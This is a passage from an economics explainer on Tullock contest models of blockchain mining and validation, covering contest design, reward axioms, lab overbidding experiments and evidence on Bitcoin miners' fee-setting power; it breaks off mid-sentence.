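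Knowing the demand curve gives a much better bound. For the ten miners, the gain from pricing is always less than 0.2025w², and the loss is always more than Y · w²/0.9. So expansion cannot be profitable if Y is at least 0.9 × 0.2025, or about 0.182. That corresponds to a reward of 0.1025, a little more than twice the true cutoff.

The general proof has to cover every demand curve with a finite monopoly profit, including those for which a modest expansion makes a very large price rise profitable. It only has to show that some finite reward is large enough, so its formula is unsuitable for judging whether an actual network's reward is large enough.

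### A miner exactly at the limit

Proposition 3.7 requires shares strictly below the withholding limit. Section B.3.1 of the paper's full version gives an example meant to show why a share equal to the limit must be excluded, but the example does not show this. The conference version by Levy and colleagues states the proposition but omits both the example and the claim it was meant to support.

In the example, demand is 1 + δ − p at prices from δ upwards, and there is one unit of block space. There are 1/δ equal miners with a unit cost of 1. The market-clearing price is δ, each miner's share is δ, and the withholding limit is also δ. If a miner raises its share by ε and then charges its best price, its profit changes by

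ε² · [1/4 − (B + δ)/(1 − δ − ε)].

This calculation is correct. The appendix then notes that the bracket is negative for any reward if δ is above 1/5, and for any δ if the reward is at least 1. It concludes that the miner would want to deviate, but a negative change means that the miner's profit falls.

For example, with four miners (δ = 1/4) and no block reward, each miner in the market-clearing outcome earns 0.0625 in fees, pays 0.0469 for computing power and keeps 0.01563. If one miner raises its share from 25 to 30 per cent and charges its best price of 0.275, it earns 0.0756, pays 0.0603 and keeps 0.01536, so its profit falls slightly.

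The bracket is negative here for every possible ε, so market clearing is an equilibrium with four miners even without a reward. With ten miners, δ is 0.1 and a reward of 0.125 is necessary. With this demand curve, a finite reward is therefore enough even when miners are exactly at the limit, which is the opposite of what the example was meant to show. The same is true of the earlier market with Q = 0.9, where nine equal miners are exactly at the limit of 11.1 per cent and a reward of 0.1 is enough.

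The claim is still true for demand curves in general, but proving it takes a different example. Suppose a tenth of users value a transaction at 1 and the rest value it at 2, so that they demand 1 unit of block space at any price up to 1, 0.9 units at prices above 1 and up to 2, and nothing at higher prices. Let Q = 1, with five equal miners that each have a unit cost of 1 and no processing cost.

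The market-clearing price is 1, and each miner has a 20 per cent share. A miner that raises its price to 2 sells 0.1 units instead of 0.2, so it earns 0.2 either way. Each miner is therefore exactly at the withholding limit.

Now let one miner increase its share by w. At a price of 1, it would sell 0.2 + w units and earn 0.2 + w. At a price of 2, it sells 0.1 + w units and earns 0.2 + 2w. The higher price therefore adds w, while the loss in the contest is

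(1 + B) · w²/(0.8 − w).

The gain exceeds the loss whenever w is less than 0.8/(2 + B). A small enough expansion is therefore profitable however large the reward, so market clearing is never an equilibrium. With a reward of 100, a miner that adds 0.4 percentage points to its share gains 0.004 from the higher price and loses about 0.002 in the contest.

The two examples differ in how the best price responds to a slightly larger share. With linear demand, a miner just above the limit wants to raise its price only slightly. Its gain and loss are then both proportional to the square of the extra share, so a large enough reward makes the loss exceed the gain. In the second example, the miner's best move is to double its price however little its share has grown. Its gain is then proportional to the extra share itself, while its loss is still proportional to the square, so whatever the reward, the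 gain exceeds the loss when the extra share is small enough.

The incentive to deviate becomes very weak as the reward grows. With a reward of 100, each of the five miners earns a profit of about 4 in the market-clearing outcome and could add at most about 0.002 by deviating. Even a small cost of adjusting investment or price would make deviating unprofitable. With a sixth equal miner, each share would fall to 16.7 per cent, strictly below the limit, and a reward of 4.76 would be enough to make market clearing an exact equilibrium.

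## How do the rules of the contest change the outcome?

A contest designer can often increase total investment by raising α or by handicapping the strongest player. The designer of an open network such as Bitcoin has much less freedom, because the network has no way to identify accounts that belong to the same owner. If α is above 1, owners gain by merging their accounts, and if it is below 1, they gain by splitting them. Only α = 1 removes both incentives. The designer can still choose what players must give up for a chance to win, which determines whether the contest uses up resources or only transfers them.

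### What is the contest for?

A politician who keeps the lobbyists' payments wants them to be high. Someone buying a service wants the most efficient supplier to win. A public ledger needs several independent participants so that none controls it, and everyone else usually prefers that the participants spend as little as possible. These aims conflict even with only two players.

Suppose miner 1 pays 0.5 per unit of computing power, miner 2 pays 1, and the prize is 100. The designer chooses α and can handicap miner 1 by counting each of its units as only a fraction a of a unit. Miner 1's share is then

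x_1 = (a · q_1)^α / [(a · q_1)^α + q_2^α].

For any a, the first-order condition has each miner spend

c_i · q_i = αY · x_1 · x_2.

The two miners therefore spend the same amount of money, which buys miner 1 twice as many units. The product x_1 · x_2 is largest when the shares are equal, because extra computing power changes the shares most in a close race. Setting a to one half cancels miner 1's cost advantage and makes the race even at any α:

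| α | Miner 1's share, no handicap | Units bought, no handicap | Spending, no handicap | Units bought, handicap | Spending, handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 36.4 | 24.3 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7 | 44.4 | 75 | 50 |
| 1.3 | 71.1% | 80.1 | 53.4 | 97.5 | 65 |
| 2 | 75% | 75 | 50 | 150 | 100 |

A higher α makes shares more sensitive to investment, which encourages both miners to buy more. It also widens miner 1's lead, which discourages them. Without a handicap, the total peaks at about 83 units when α is about 1.38, where miner 2 only breaks even. Above that, no pure equilibrium exists. At α = 2, miner 1 runs 50 units, while miner 2 runs 50 units half the time and none otherwise. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* calls this kind of equilibrium "semi-mixed". The last row therefore gives averages for the case without a handicap.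 At even higher α, average investments and payoffs are the same as in an all-pay auction, so the average total here is 75 units.

The handicap works because strengthening miner 1's rival makes both miners invest more. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, finds that both players invest more when the underdog's valuation of the prize rises, but that when the favourite's valuation rises, the favourite invests more and the underdog invests less. In *Maximum efforts in contests with asymmetric valuations* (Nti, 2004), the rule that maximises total effort therefore discounts the effort of the player with the higher valuation, which in mining is the miner with the lower cost.

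Nti's result about weights applies to contests without increasing returns. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in their survey *Contest Functions* that if the designer may use any rule, an all-pay auction with a minimum bid equal to the higher valuation is best. Here, the rule that produces the most computing power would therefore pay only the miner with the most computing power, and only if it runs at least 200 units. Miner 1 could just afford this by spending the whole prize, and miner 2 would stay out, leaving the network with a single miner.

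Handicapping also has a drawback if the designer wants the more efficient miner to win. At α = 1, it cuts miner 1's share from 66.7 to 50 per cent and its profit from 44.4 to 25, and raises miner 2's profit from 11.1 to 25. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016) show that a designer can vary the parameters of an asymmetric Tullock rule to give two players any shares of the prize as profit, as long as these add up to less than the whole prize.

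A designer may care about the players' profits as well as their spending. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Epstein and Nitzan in which a government values both. If it gives the lobbyists' welfare a weight below one third, it prefers an all-pay auction to any Tullock contest with α up to 1. But a contest with α between 1 and 2 can be better still when one lobbyist has much more at stake, as in the example (83 units compared with 75).

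### More than two players

With three or more players, the designer also has to decide who should take part. *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009) proves that a best rule exists and gives an algorithm for finding the active players. The best rule may exclude very weak players, but it always keeps at least three active. Their later article, *Effort maximization in asymmetric contest games with heterogeneous contestants* (2013), gives the best weights in closed form.

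In the original three-miner contest, with unit costs of 0.8, 1 and 1, total computing power is 71.4 units. With suitable weights at α = 1, a designer can produce any set of shares, and the total is then

Y · Σ x_i(1 − x_i)/c_i.

Total computing power is largest when miner 1 has a 35.7 per cent share and the others have 32.1 per cent each, which requires counting each of miner 1's units as about 84 per cent of one of theirs. Even then, the total rises only to 72.3. Equal shares would give 72.2, because they shift too much away from miner 1, which buys computing power most cheaply.

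Bringing in a weaker miner can raise the total more. A fourth miner with a unit cost of 1.5 would stay out of the ordinary contest. If the designer counted each of its units as about 1.29 units from miner 2 or 3, and also adjusted miner 1's weight, the total would rise to 74.7. A miner with a unit cost of 3 would still be too expensive to include.

Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, study many more contests and objectives using a method that does not require solving for the equilibrium explicitly. They find that the usual advice to level the playing field does not hold in general. In *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2023), two players start out not knowing what the prize is worth, and the designer can give them information about its value as well as bias the scoring. Giving both players the same information and offsetting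 any advantage always maximises expected total effort, but the best design depends on the objective.

Adding players does not always increase effort, either. Gama and Rietzke show that total impact can fall as the number of players rises when returns are strongly increasing and there is a chance that nobody wins.

### Why open networks use α = 1

A designer who wanted miners to spend less might choose a low α. With α = 0.5, the two miners in the table would spend 24.3 instead of 44.4. The hash race in Bitcoin automatically produces α = 1, but *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) describes how a protocol could approximate almost any other rule.

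The protocol can estimate each miner's hashrate by recording "partial solutions", which solve an easier version of the puzzle. If a partial solution is 1,024 times as easy to find as a full one, the network finds about 1,024 of them per block. A miner with a tenth of the hashrate finds about 102, usually give or take ten or so. The estimate is more accurate when there are more partial solutions, and the protocol can use it to divide the reward by any formula.

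The difficulty is that the protocol sees accounts, not owners. Anyone can create a new account, or run several owners' machines under one. Splitting q units equally among m accounts gives a total impact of

m · (q/m)^α = m^(1−α) · q^α.

If the contest's exponent, α, is below 1, an owner's share of the reward rises with m, the number of accounts it uses. Suppose an owner and a rival each have 50 units and α = 0.5. With one account each, they share the reward equally. If only the owner splits its machines, it gets 58.6 per cent with two accounts and 90.9 per cent with 100. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. The rival would do the same, and miners would end up being rewarded for creating accounts.

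If α is above 1, splitting reduces an owner's reward and merging increases it. With α = 2, two owners with 25 units each would together get 33.3 per cent of the reward against a rival with 50, or 50 per cent if they used a single account. At α = 1, they would get half either way.

Handicaps fail for the same reason. A miner whose units counted for half would open a new account that the protocol could not link to the old one.

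All this takes each owner's computing power as given. At α = 1, the number of accounts is irrelevant, but a merger that puts two owners' investment decisions under one management can still change profits. If two of three identical miners merge and everyone adjusts their investment, the pair's combined profit rises from 22.2 to 25, because the merged firm competes less hard. If two of four identical miners merge, their combined profit falls from 12.5 to 11.1, because their rivals expand.

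### Which properties lead to which rule?

Economists have also worked in the opposite direction, by listing the properties a rule should have and finding every rule that has them. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, did this for contests in general. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, restates the assumptions for three or more players and continuous rules:

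- a player that invests more gets a larger share, unless it already has everything
- the way any group of players divides its combined share does not depend on what players outside the group invest
- multiplying everyone's investment by the same number leaves all shares unchanged
- the rule treats all players alike, so two players who swap investments also swap shares

Only Tullock's formula, with some positive α, has all these properties. The third property means that shares are the same whether we count hashes or billions of hashes. If shares instead had to stay the same when everyone invested the same extra amount, they would depend on the differences between miners' investments. A miner with 20 units facing one with 10 would then do as well as a miner with 1,010 facing one with 1,000, which makes little sense for hashing.

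He and colleagues say that similar assumptions single out a broader formula in which each player has its own exponent. That formula lacks the third property. If one player's exponent is 1 and another's is 2, doubling both investments doubles the first player's impact but quadruples the second's.

These assumptions leave α open. Yu narrows it down with another, "no advantageous reallocation", which requires that moving investment between two players leave everyone else's share unchanged. Together with the first two assumptions, this forces each share to be

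x_i = (b_i + q_i)/Σ_j (b_j + q_j),

where b_i is a head start, a bonus that does not depend on investment. An open network could not offer one, because every new account would claim it. Yu shows that head starts disappear if inactive players must have no effect on anyone else's share, which leaves Tullock's formula with α = 1.

Chen and colleagues derive the same formula by considering how miners might split or merge accounts. They assume that miners care only about their average reward. They require the protocol to pay nonnegative rewards, treat all accounts alike and always pay out the full reward. They also require that no miner can gain by splitting its computing power among several accounts, and that no group can make all its members better off by merging accounts and sharing the proceeds in proportion to computing power. The proportional rule is the only one that meets these conditions.

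To see why, suppose one miner has 3 units and two others have 1 each. If the large miner split into three accounts of 1 unit, all five accounts would be identical and each would get a fifth. If the rule gave the unsplit miner less than three fifths, it would gain by splitting. If the rule gave it more, three separate owners with 1 unit each would gain by merging. So the large miner must get exactly three fifths, and the two small miners, being identical, get a fifth each. With several large miners, the proof works by splitting them one at a time.

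If the protocol may keep part of the reward, more rules are possible. Chen and colleagues find that, under a slightly stronger condition against merging, the reward must still be proportional, but the amount paid out can depend on total computing power, as long as it never falls when that total rises. Designers who want miners to spend less can therefore pay out less, although a smaller block reward may also make attacks cheaper and give miners more reason to use their pricing power.

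Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin: An Axiomatic Approach and an Impossibility Theorem*, start from a shorter list of conditions: miners are anonymous and have no reason to consolidate or use false identities. Every protocol with these properties has the same reward scheme as Bitcoin. Both papers also prove that no reward scheme of this kind can satisfy all their conditions if miners dislike risk.

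Suppose a reward of r is worth √r to a miner. Two equal miners each win a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, so the expected value to each is 0.1. If they merge and split every reward, each gets half a reward with probability 0.2, which is worth 0.2 × √0.5, or 0.141. Both gain, although their average reward is unchanged. A rule could discourage merging by paying merged accounts less, but then a single large miner would gain by splitting its account. Mining pools are therefore hard to avoid when each block has a single winner.

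With Chen and colleagues' partial solutions, the protocol could still choose one miner at random to add the block but divide the reward among all miners in proportion to the partial solutions each produced. If the division were exact, miners would bear no risk and would not need a pool to smooth their income.

### The potential function and the three-quarters bound

Proportional rules often give part of the prize to players who value it less than others do. Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis worked out in 2004 how much value this can lose, in a result that Garimidi and colleagues apply to blockchains. If player i gets a value of U_i(x) from a share x, and each unit of investment costs 1, the equilibrium shares are those that maximise

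Σ [(1 − x_i) · U_i(x_i) + ∫ U_i(y) dy],

with the integral running from 0 to x_i and the shares adding up to 1. This sum is a potential function, a single quantity whose maximum gives the equilibrium of the whole game. The result requires each U_i to be increasing and concave, with no value from a share of zero.

When a player values a share x_i of the prize at v_i · x_i, its term becomes v_i · (x_i − x_i²/2). The slope of this term is v_i(1 − x_i), which is also the player's marginal return multiplied by total investment, B. At the maximum, the slope equals B for every active player, so each active player's share is 1 − B/v_i, as in the mining model. Because of the squared term, the prize does not all go to the player who values it most.

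Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the total value in equilibrium is always at least three quarters of the maximum. With proportional values, the proof is short. The player with the highest value, v_1, gets a share of 1 − B/v_1. The others get B/v_1 between them, and each active player values the prize at more than B. Total value is therefore at least

v_1 − B + B²/v_1.

The total value is smallest when B is half of v_1, where it equals three quarters of v_1. The worst case is one player who values the prize at 100 and a very large number who value it at 50. The first player gets half the prize and the others share the other half, so the total value is 50 + 25 = 75.

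This measure leaves out the players' payments, which total 50 in the worst case. If they pay another party, that party gains what they lose, and the total remains 75. If they burn electricity worth 50 instead, only 25 of the possible 100 is left. The bound is also of little use for mining when a block is worth the same to every miner, because the total reward is then the same however the winners divide it, and only the amount spent to win it differs.

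### Proof of stake

In a proof-of-stake network such as Ethereum, validators lock up currency, and the protocol chooses one of them to add each block, with probability proportional to its stake. Garimidi and colleagues treat the return a validator could have earned elsewhere, such as on US Treasury bills, as its investment cost. A validator that locks up 1,000 dollars of currency when it could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere gives up 40 dollars a year.

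Unlike electricity, the stake is not used up, and the validator can eventually take it back. The lost return costs the validator money but is not a payment to anyone, and it is a cost to society only to the extent that locking up the currency prevents productive investment. Garimidi and colleagues note that in practice other people supply most of the stake, so validators mainly bear operating costs, which do use resources. Their model leaves this out.

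Validators also differ in how much they can earn from a block. Whoever chooses the order of transactions can profit from it, for example by placing its own trade ahead of someone else's, and some validators are much better at this than others. Garimidi and colleagues give each validator a multiplier for its earnings per block, which affects shares in the same way as a lower unit cost. If at least k rivals can each earn at least a fraction γ of what the best validator earns, no validator's equilibrium share exceeds

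1 − γk/(k + γ).

The bound comes from the case where the best validator has a unit cost of 1 and each of k rivals has a unit cost of 1/γ. The participation threshold is then (1 + k/γ)/k, and the best validator's share equals the bound. More rivals, or rivals with lower costs, would only reduce that share.

With ten rivals at least 90 per cent as good as the best validator, the bound is 17.4 per cent (Garimidi and colleagues give 17.5 in their letter). A hundred such rivals would lower it to 10.8 per cent, but adding more could never bring it below 10 per cent. If the ten rivals were exactly as good as the leader, the bound would be 9.1 per cent.

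Ethereum reduces these differences by letting validators auction off the job of assembling a block to specialised builders. The winning builder pays its bid to the validator, who earns roughly that amount regardless of skill. In the model, validators' expected earnings become nearly equal when many builders compete. But the auction moves the concentration to the builders, and in 2025 three of them produced 96 per cent of Ethereum's blocks.

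### Lotteries for block-building rights

One proposal would replace the builders' auction with a lottery. Builders would buy tickets from the protocol, which would draw one ticket for each block and give the ticket's owner the exclusive right to build that block. The protocol would not refund losing tickets, so the lottery is a Tullock contest with α = 1, but the payments are transfers to the protocol.

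Suppose three builders value the right at 100, 80 and 80. Their equilibrium shares are 42.9, 28.6 and 28.6 per cent, the same as those of the three miners, because the ratios are the same. Together they pay the protocol 57.1. In a first-price auction where everyone knows these values, the first builder would always win at a price of about 80. The lottery reduces the winner's average value from 100 to 88.6 and the protocol's revenue from about 80 to 57.1, but it keeps three builders active instead of one.

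Garimidi and colleagues assume that winners cannot resell the right. If they could, the builder who values it most might buy it from the others after the draw, and one firm could again build most blocks.

### Markets for cryptographic proofs

Some networks have specialised "provers" carry out a large computation and produce a short proof of the result that everyone else can check quickly. In the market that Garimidi and colleagues describe, a buyer posts a reward r and provers submit nonrefundable bids. Each prover's chance of getting the job is proportional to its bid. Only the chosen prover does the work and collects the reward, so winning is worth r − c_i to prover i, where c_i is its cost of doing the work.

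Suppose the reward is 10 and three provers have costs of 2, 4 and 4. Winning is therefore worth 8, 6 and 6 to them. They bid a total of 4.4 and win 45.5, 27.3 and 27.3 per cent of the time. Making the proof costs 3.1 on average, but would cost 2 if the cheapest prover always did it. The extra 1.1 is the resource cost of keeping three provers in the market. Only the winning prover does the work, whereas in Bitcoin the losing miners have also done it.

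If the bids go to the buyer, they are a transfer. But in a market open to anyone, a buyer could secretly enter as a prover with an enormous bid, almost certainly win, get its own bid back and keep everyone else's. The protocol destroys the bids to prevent this. Destroying currency uses almost no resources, and any resulting rise in the value of the remaining currency goes to its holders.

The size of the reward affects who takes part, unlike in the basic mining model. A fourth prover with a cost of 7 would value the job at only 3 when the reward is 10, less than the 4.4 it would need to join. If the buyer raised the reward to 20, the fourth prover would value the job at 13 and win about 10 per cent of the time. Cost differences matter less when the reward is higher, so a buyer who knows the provers' costs can choose a reward that attracts the number of provers it wants.

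## How well does the model match experiments and actual mining?

In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than the Nash equilibrium amount, but they respond to most rule changes as the theory predicts. Evidence from Bitcoin is harder to interpret because machine owners often do not choose the transactions and blocks can have unused space for technical reasons. In the basic model, the size of the prize does not affect who mines, but limits on miners' capacity change this central result.

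### Spending in the laboratory

Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment on Tullock's game in 1989. They put people in pairs that changed from round to round and had each pair compete for 8 dollars. With α = 1, each player spends 2 dollars in equilibrium, but Baye and colleagues report that players actually spent an average of 2.24 dollars.

Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, objected that Millner and Pratt had let people bid in sequence during a time interval instead of choosing once, simultaneously. In their experiment, 66 people played 30 rounds against changing opponents. Each round, they received 15 points and could spend any whole number of them competing for a prize of 13 points. A printed table showed the expected earnings for every pair of choices. The equilibrium is to spend 3, and spending more gives lower expected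 earnings than spending 3, whatever the opponent does. The most common choice was 3, but the average was 5.05, falling to 4.50 in the last ten rounds.

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) compares 30 studies of contests between identical players. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, and the median excess was 72 per cent. In some studies, participants lost money on average. Song and Trevisan, in a 2026 working paper, still describe overspending as the consistent finding. A wider survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta also covers tournaments. There, by contrast, Sheremeta reports that average effort is close to the theoretical prediction.

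The excess grows with the number of players. Sheremeta cites an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which people overspent by 30 per cent in pairs, 61 per cent in groups of four and 230 per cent in groups of nine. The table converts these and other results into total spending as a percentage of the prize. It includes an experiment that Sheremeta ran in 2011 with two budgets, and the 2026 experiment by Duffy and colleagues in which the lowest earner risked removal.

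| Experiment (α = 1) | Players | Equilibrium spending | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millner and Pratt | 2 | 50% | 56% |
| Potters and colleagues | 2 | 46% | 78% |
| Lim and colleagues | 2 | 50% | 65% |
| Lim and colleagues | 4 | 75% | 121% |
| Lim and colleagues | 9 | 89% | 293% |
| Sheremeta, budget of half the prize | 4 | 75% | 98% |
| Sheremeta, budget of a third of the prize | 4 | 75% | 70% |
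| Duffy and colleagues | 4 | 75% | about 100% |

Millner and Pratt also tested α = 3. They used the first-order condition to predict that each player would spend 6 dollars, for a combined 150 per cent of the prize. Players actually spent 3.34 dollars each, or 84 per cent of the prize in total. The prediction misapplied the theory, because no pure equilibrium exists at α = 3. Baye and colleagues find the results consistent with the mixed equilibrium.

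Potters and colleagues also tested a contest in which the higher bid always won. The average bid was 5.96, almost exactly the predicted 6, although individual bids did not follow the predicted distribution.

### Why people overspend

Some of the excess probably comes from mistakes. Someone who picked an amount at random between zero and their whole budget would spend half of it on average, however many rivals they had. Equilibrium spending per player falls as the group grows, so random choices exceed it by more. With a budget equal to the prize, average random spending would be 100 per cent above the equilibrium amount in a group of two and 406 per cent above it in a group of nine.

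Sheremeta's 2011 experiment tested this idea by changing the budget. Four people competed for 120 points, and the equilibrium was to spend 22.5 each. They spent 29.3 on average with budgets of 60 points and 21.0 with budgets of 40. Purely random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. The result fits the explanation well, but a larger budget also makes people richer, which could make them spend more. In an analysis of the same 30 studies, described in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024), overspending first rises with the budget and then falls.

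Wrong guesses about rivals explain less of the overspending. If the prize is Y, rivals spend R in total and each unit costs 1, a player's best response is √(YR) − R, which is never more than a quarter of the prize. With two players, the equilibrium is also a quarter of the prize, so no belief about the rival can justify spending more than the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta applies this argument to contests in general, but it works only for two players. In his four-player experiment, someone who expected the other three to spend only 10 each would do best by spending 30, which is above the equilibrium. But rivals actually spent far more than 10 each, and Sheremeta notes that people overspend even when they see their rivals' choices first.

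People may also enjoy winning. In an earlier experiment, Sheremeta ended the session with a contest for a prize of zero, in which any spending was a certain loss. More than 40 per cent of participants spent something, and those who spent more in this contest had also tended to spend more when the prize was 120. Equilibrium spending is proportional to the value of the prize, so the pleasure of winning would have to be worth 72 per cent of the prize to explain the median excess by itself. If winning were equally enjoyable in groups of every size, the percentage excess would also be the same in all of them, so this pleasure would not explain the results of Lim and colleagues.

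Explaining overspending by a concern for relative profit, as in an evolutionarily stable strategy, has the opposite limitation. This explanation predicts that overspending is larger, in percentage terms, in pairs than in big groups, and that total spending is no higher than the prize.

Overconfidence could push spending above the prize. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) model players who overestimate how much their effort achieves. In their model, spending rises with overconfidence at first, then falls once overconfidence is high relative to the number of players.

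How experimenters present the contest also affects spending. *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets* (Shogren and Baik, 1991) reports behaviour consistent with equilibrium among players who were given a table of expected payoffs. But they faced the same opponent repeatedly, which makes it easier to cooperate by spending less, and they could spend no more than 24 on a prize of 32. Potters and colleagues provided a similar table without the repeated opponent or the spending limit, and still found overspending. When Chowdhury and colleagues ran the contest as an explicit raffle, people started with lower bids and moved faster towards their best responses, and median spending approached the equilibrium. Much of the usual overspending may therefore come from people who have not yet understood the odds.

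Mining companies have more reason to learn not to overspend than students in experiments do, because a miner that keeps overspending runs out of money, while a student loses part of a budget that the experimenter provided. Pools also remove much of the thrill of winning, since members receive a steady share of the reward. The experiments are therefore a better guide to whether miners' spending will rise or fall than to how much they spend. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that most predictions about direction hold despite the overspending, including that inequality between players discourages effort.

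### Who decides in a mining pool?

In Levy and colleagues' model, a single miner decides both how much computing power to run and which transactions to include. In a mining pool, the owners of the machines make the first decision, and the pool's operator usually makes the second. Investment therefore depends on each owner's share of the computing power, while pricing usually depends on the whole pool's share.

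Suppose 100 identical owners belong to five equal pools. The investment contest has 100 players, who together spend 99 per cent of the prize. Treating the pools as the players would wrongly predict 80 per cent. Pricing, however, is a contest between the five pools. In the earlier market with demand of 1 − p and Q = 0.9, withholding block space is profitable for anyone who controls more than 11.1 per cent of the total. Each pool controls 20 per cent, so it would profit from withholding even though each owner has only 1 per cent.

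A pool that withholds space risks losing its members. If one of the five raises the price from 0.10 to 0.14, the most profitable price for a pool of its size, its fee income rises from 0.0180 to 0.0196. The other pools sell all their space at the same price and earn 0.0252 each. A member of the withholding pool could earn 29 per cent more in fees by switching. With a block reward of 1 per unit of block space, switching would raise the member's total income by only about 3 per cent, so fewer members might switch. If all the pools withheld equally, members would have no better pool to join. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, by Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah, also argues that members' freedom to switch pools reduces the danger from large pools.

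A pool can also grow when miners who already own machines switch to it. Total computing power then stays the same, so the formula for the loss from overinvestment does not apply. But the pool has to pay these miners at least what they could earn elsewhere, which is difficult if it leaves block space unsold.

Pools can exercise pricing power only over fees, which have been a small part of miners' revenue. *Market Power and the Bitcoin Protocol* (Lehar and Parlour, 2025) covers all 900 million Bitcoin transactions up to September 2023. The average fee in that data implies that users paid about 270,000 bitcoins in total, while the protocol had issued about 19.5 million to miners. Fees were thus about 1.4 per cent of the bitcoins miners received.

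Fees have averaged about 0.33 bitcoins per block. With the current block reward of 3.125 bitcoins, fees at that average would be 10 per cent of revenue, and the reward would be about nine times the fees. In the earlier examples with linear demand, the reward needed to prevent overinvestment for pricing power was at most 2.9 times the fees. If fees per block stayed at their historical average, the reward would fall to 2.3 times the fees after two more halvings.

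### Do miners leave blocks unfilled on purpose?

Lehar and Parlour provide the closest test of miners' pricing power. They compared blocks with records of the mempool, the pool of transactions waiting for a place in a block. A miner that cared only about its current block would fill it whenever enough fee-paying transactions were waiting, and choose the ones that paid best.

The pricing strategy they have in mind differs from the one in the withholding test. In their model, blocks have room for everyone, and miners raise future fees by making low-paying users wait. Impatient users value a transaction at v_h if it gets into the next block and at nothing otherwise. Patient users value it at v_l if it gets into either of the next two blocks. Let η be the probability that a strategic miner, one that refuses transactions without a fee, finds the next block. An impatient user who offers no fee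 still gets in with probability 1 − η, so such a user will pay up to

η · v_h.

A patient user has two chances to have a transaction included for free and will pay up to η² · v_l. If η is one half, v_h is 10 and v_l is 4, the fee is 5 for impatient users and 1 for patient users. To stop impatient users from offering only 1, strategic miners must also delay most of the transactions that pay the lower fee, eight out of nine in this example.

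A strategic miner gives up revenue now to keep users willing to pay later. This is more worthwhile for a large miner because it will find more of the future blocks and has more influence on what users expect.

Lehar and Parlour found unused block space on every day in their data. For 82 per cent of the blocks that were not full, the mempool held enough transactions to fill them. They estimate that miners passed up at most 1.19 billion dollars in fees. This is an upper limit because the calculation can count the same waiting transaction for several blocks.

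In the Bitcoin forum thread *Lehar / Parlour Paper*, Micah541 (2026) asked whether others accepted these findings. Anthony Towns replied that the definition of a full block was too strict. Lehar and Parlour call a block full if it has at most 2,000 of its 4 million weight units unused. Bitcoin's standard software sets aside 8,000 units for the transaction that pays the miner, which often needs fewer than 2,000. A miner that uses the default settings therefore leaves about 6,000 units empty, and the blocks Towns checked mostly fit this pattern.

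Towns checked blocks from 2026, but Lehar and Parlour's summary statistics suggest that the same thing happened earlier. The median transaction in their data is in a block with 6,961 unused units. Under their definition, fewer than 3 per cent of the blocks they matched to the mempool count as full.

There was also little unused space when demand was high. In April 2021, the busiest month in the data, an average day's blocks had room for about 3,000 more typical transactions, which is less than one empty block would hold and about 0.5 per cent of a day's capacity. If the elasticity of demand were 0.2, withholding that much space would raise the price by only about 2.5 per cent.

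Empty blocks are harder to explain by default settings. They made up 0.73 per cent of blocks from 2016 onwards in Lehar and Parlour's data, and on one day in December 2017 a pool mined two, one of them while more than 130,000 transactions were waiting. Lehar and Parlour reject the technical explanation that miners produce empty blocks while they learn which transactions the previous block used. They note that this delay is now well under a second, and that empty blocks since 2013 arrived on average 9.69 minutes after the previous block, about the same as full ones.

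More recent data support the technical explanation. In the discussion that Micah541 began, Antoine Poinsot counted 278 empty blocks among about 100,000 mined between July 2023 and June 2025. The vast majority had timestamps within a minute of the previous block. If miners had chosen to leave blocks empty regardless of timing, only about a tenth would have come so quickly. Among a similar number of blocks mined between 2015 and early 2017, Poinsot found 2,523 empty ones, 99 of them at least ten minutes after the previous block. Poorly run pools may explain some of these, and the thread also mentions a hidden technique for speeding up mining as a suspected cause.

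Lehar and Parlour also found that miners often included a transaction while others offering higher fees were waiting. On some days this affected up to 90 per cent of transactions. Towns objects that their measure compares total fees instead of fees per unit of space. A miner that chooses a 900-unit transaction paying 1 dollar over a 4,000-unit transaction paying 2 dollars earns more per unit, but would appear to ignore a higher fee. Some users also pay miners privately for faster processing, and the recorded fee doesn't include these payments.

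A power cut in April 2021 offers a more direct test. Chinese authorities cut off electricity in Xinjiang after a series of coal mining accidents, and Bitcoin lost about 35 per cent of its computing power. Lehar and Parlour treat this as an increase in the other miners' shares that did not affect users' demand. They estimate that the highest-paying quarter of users then paid 34 to 40 dollars more.

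But the power cut also reduced the supply of block space. With 35 per cent less computing power and unchanged difficulty, blocks would take about 15 minutes on average instead of ten, so users would have paid more to avoid the longer queue even if no miner had withheld anything. The estimate also depends heavily on the other variables in the regression. Without them, the additional increase for high-paying users is −0.8 dollars, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

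Other findings are harder to dismiss because they do not depend on how a full block is defined. New pools mined blocks up to 23 per cent larger than established pools in their first 100 days, then gradually became more like them. Fees within a block also varied more when mining was more concentrated, as the model predicts. However, the concentration index has only one value per day, so the regressions may not separate its effect from that of other changes over the same period.

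Lehar and Parlour estimate that excessive fees cost users about 300 million dollars a year, treating fees above the 25th percentile of each block as excessive. By this measure, fees would appear excessive in any market where some users pay much more than others. In Huberman and colleagues' queueing model, for example, fees differ even though no miner withholds space.

### Limited capacity and new hardware

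In the basic model, a miner can always double its computing power by doubling its spending. Real miners sign contracts for a limited amount of cheap electricity. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* represents this with a cost that rises faster as a miner grows,

c_i · q_i + (d/2) · q_i²,

where a larger d means tighter capacity. An active miner now invests until

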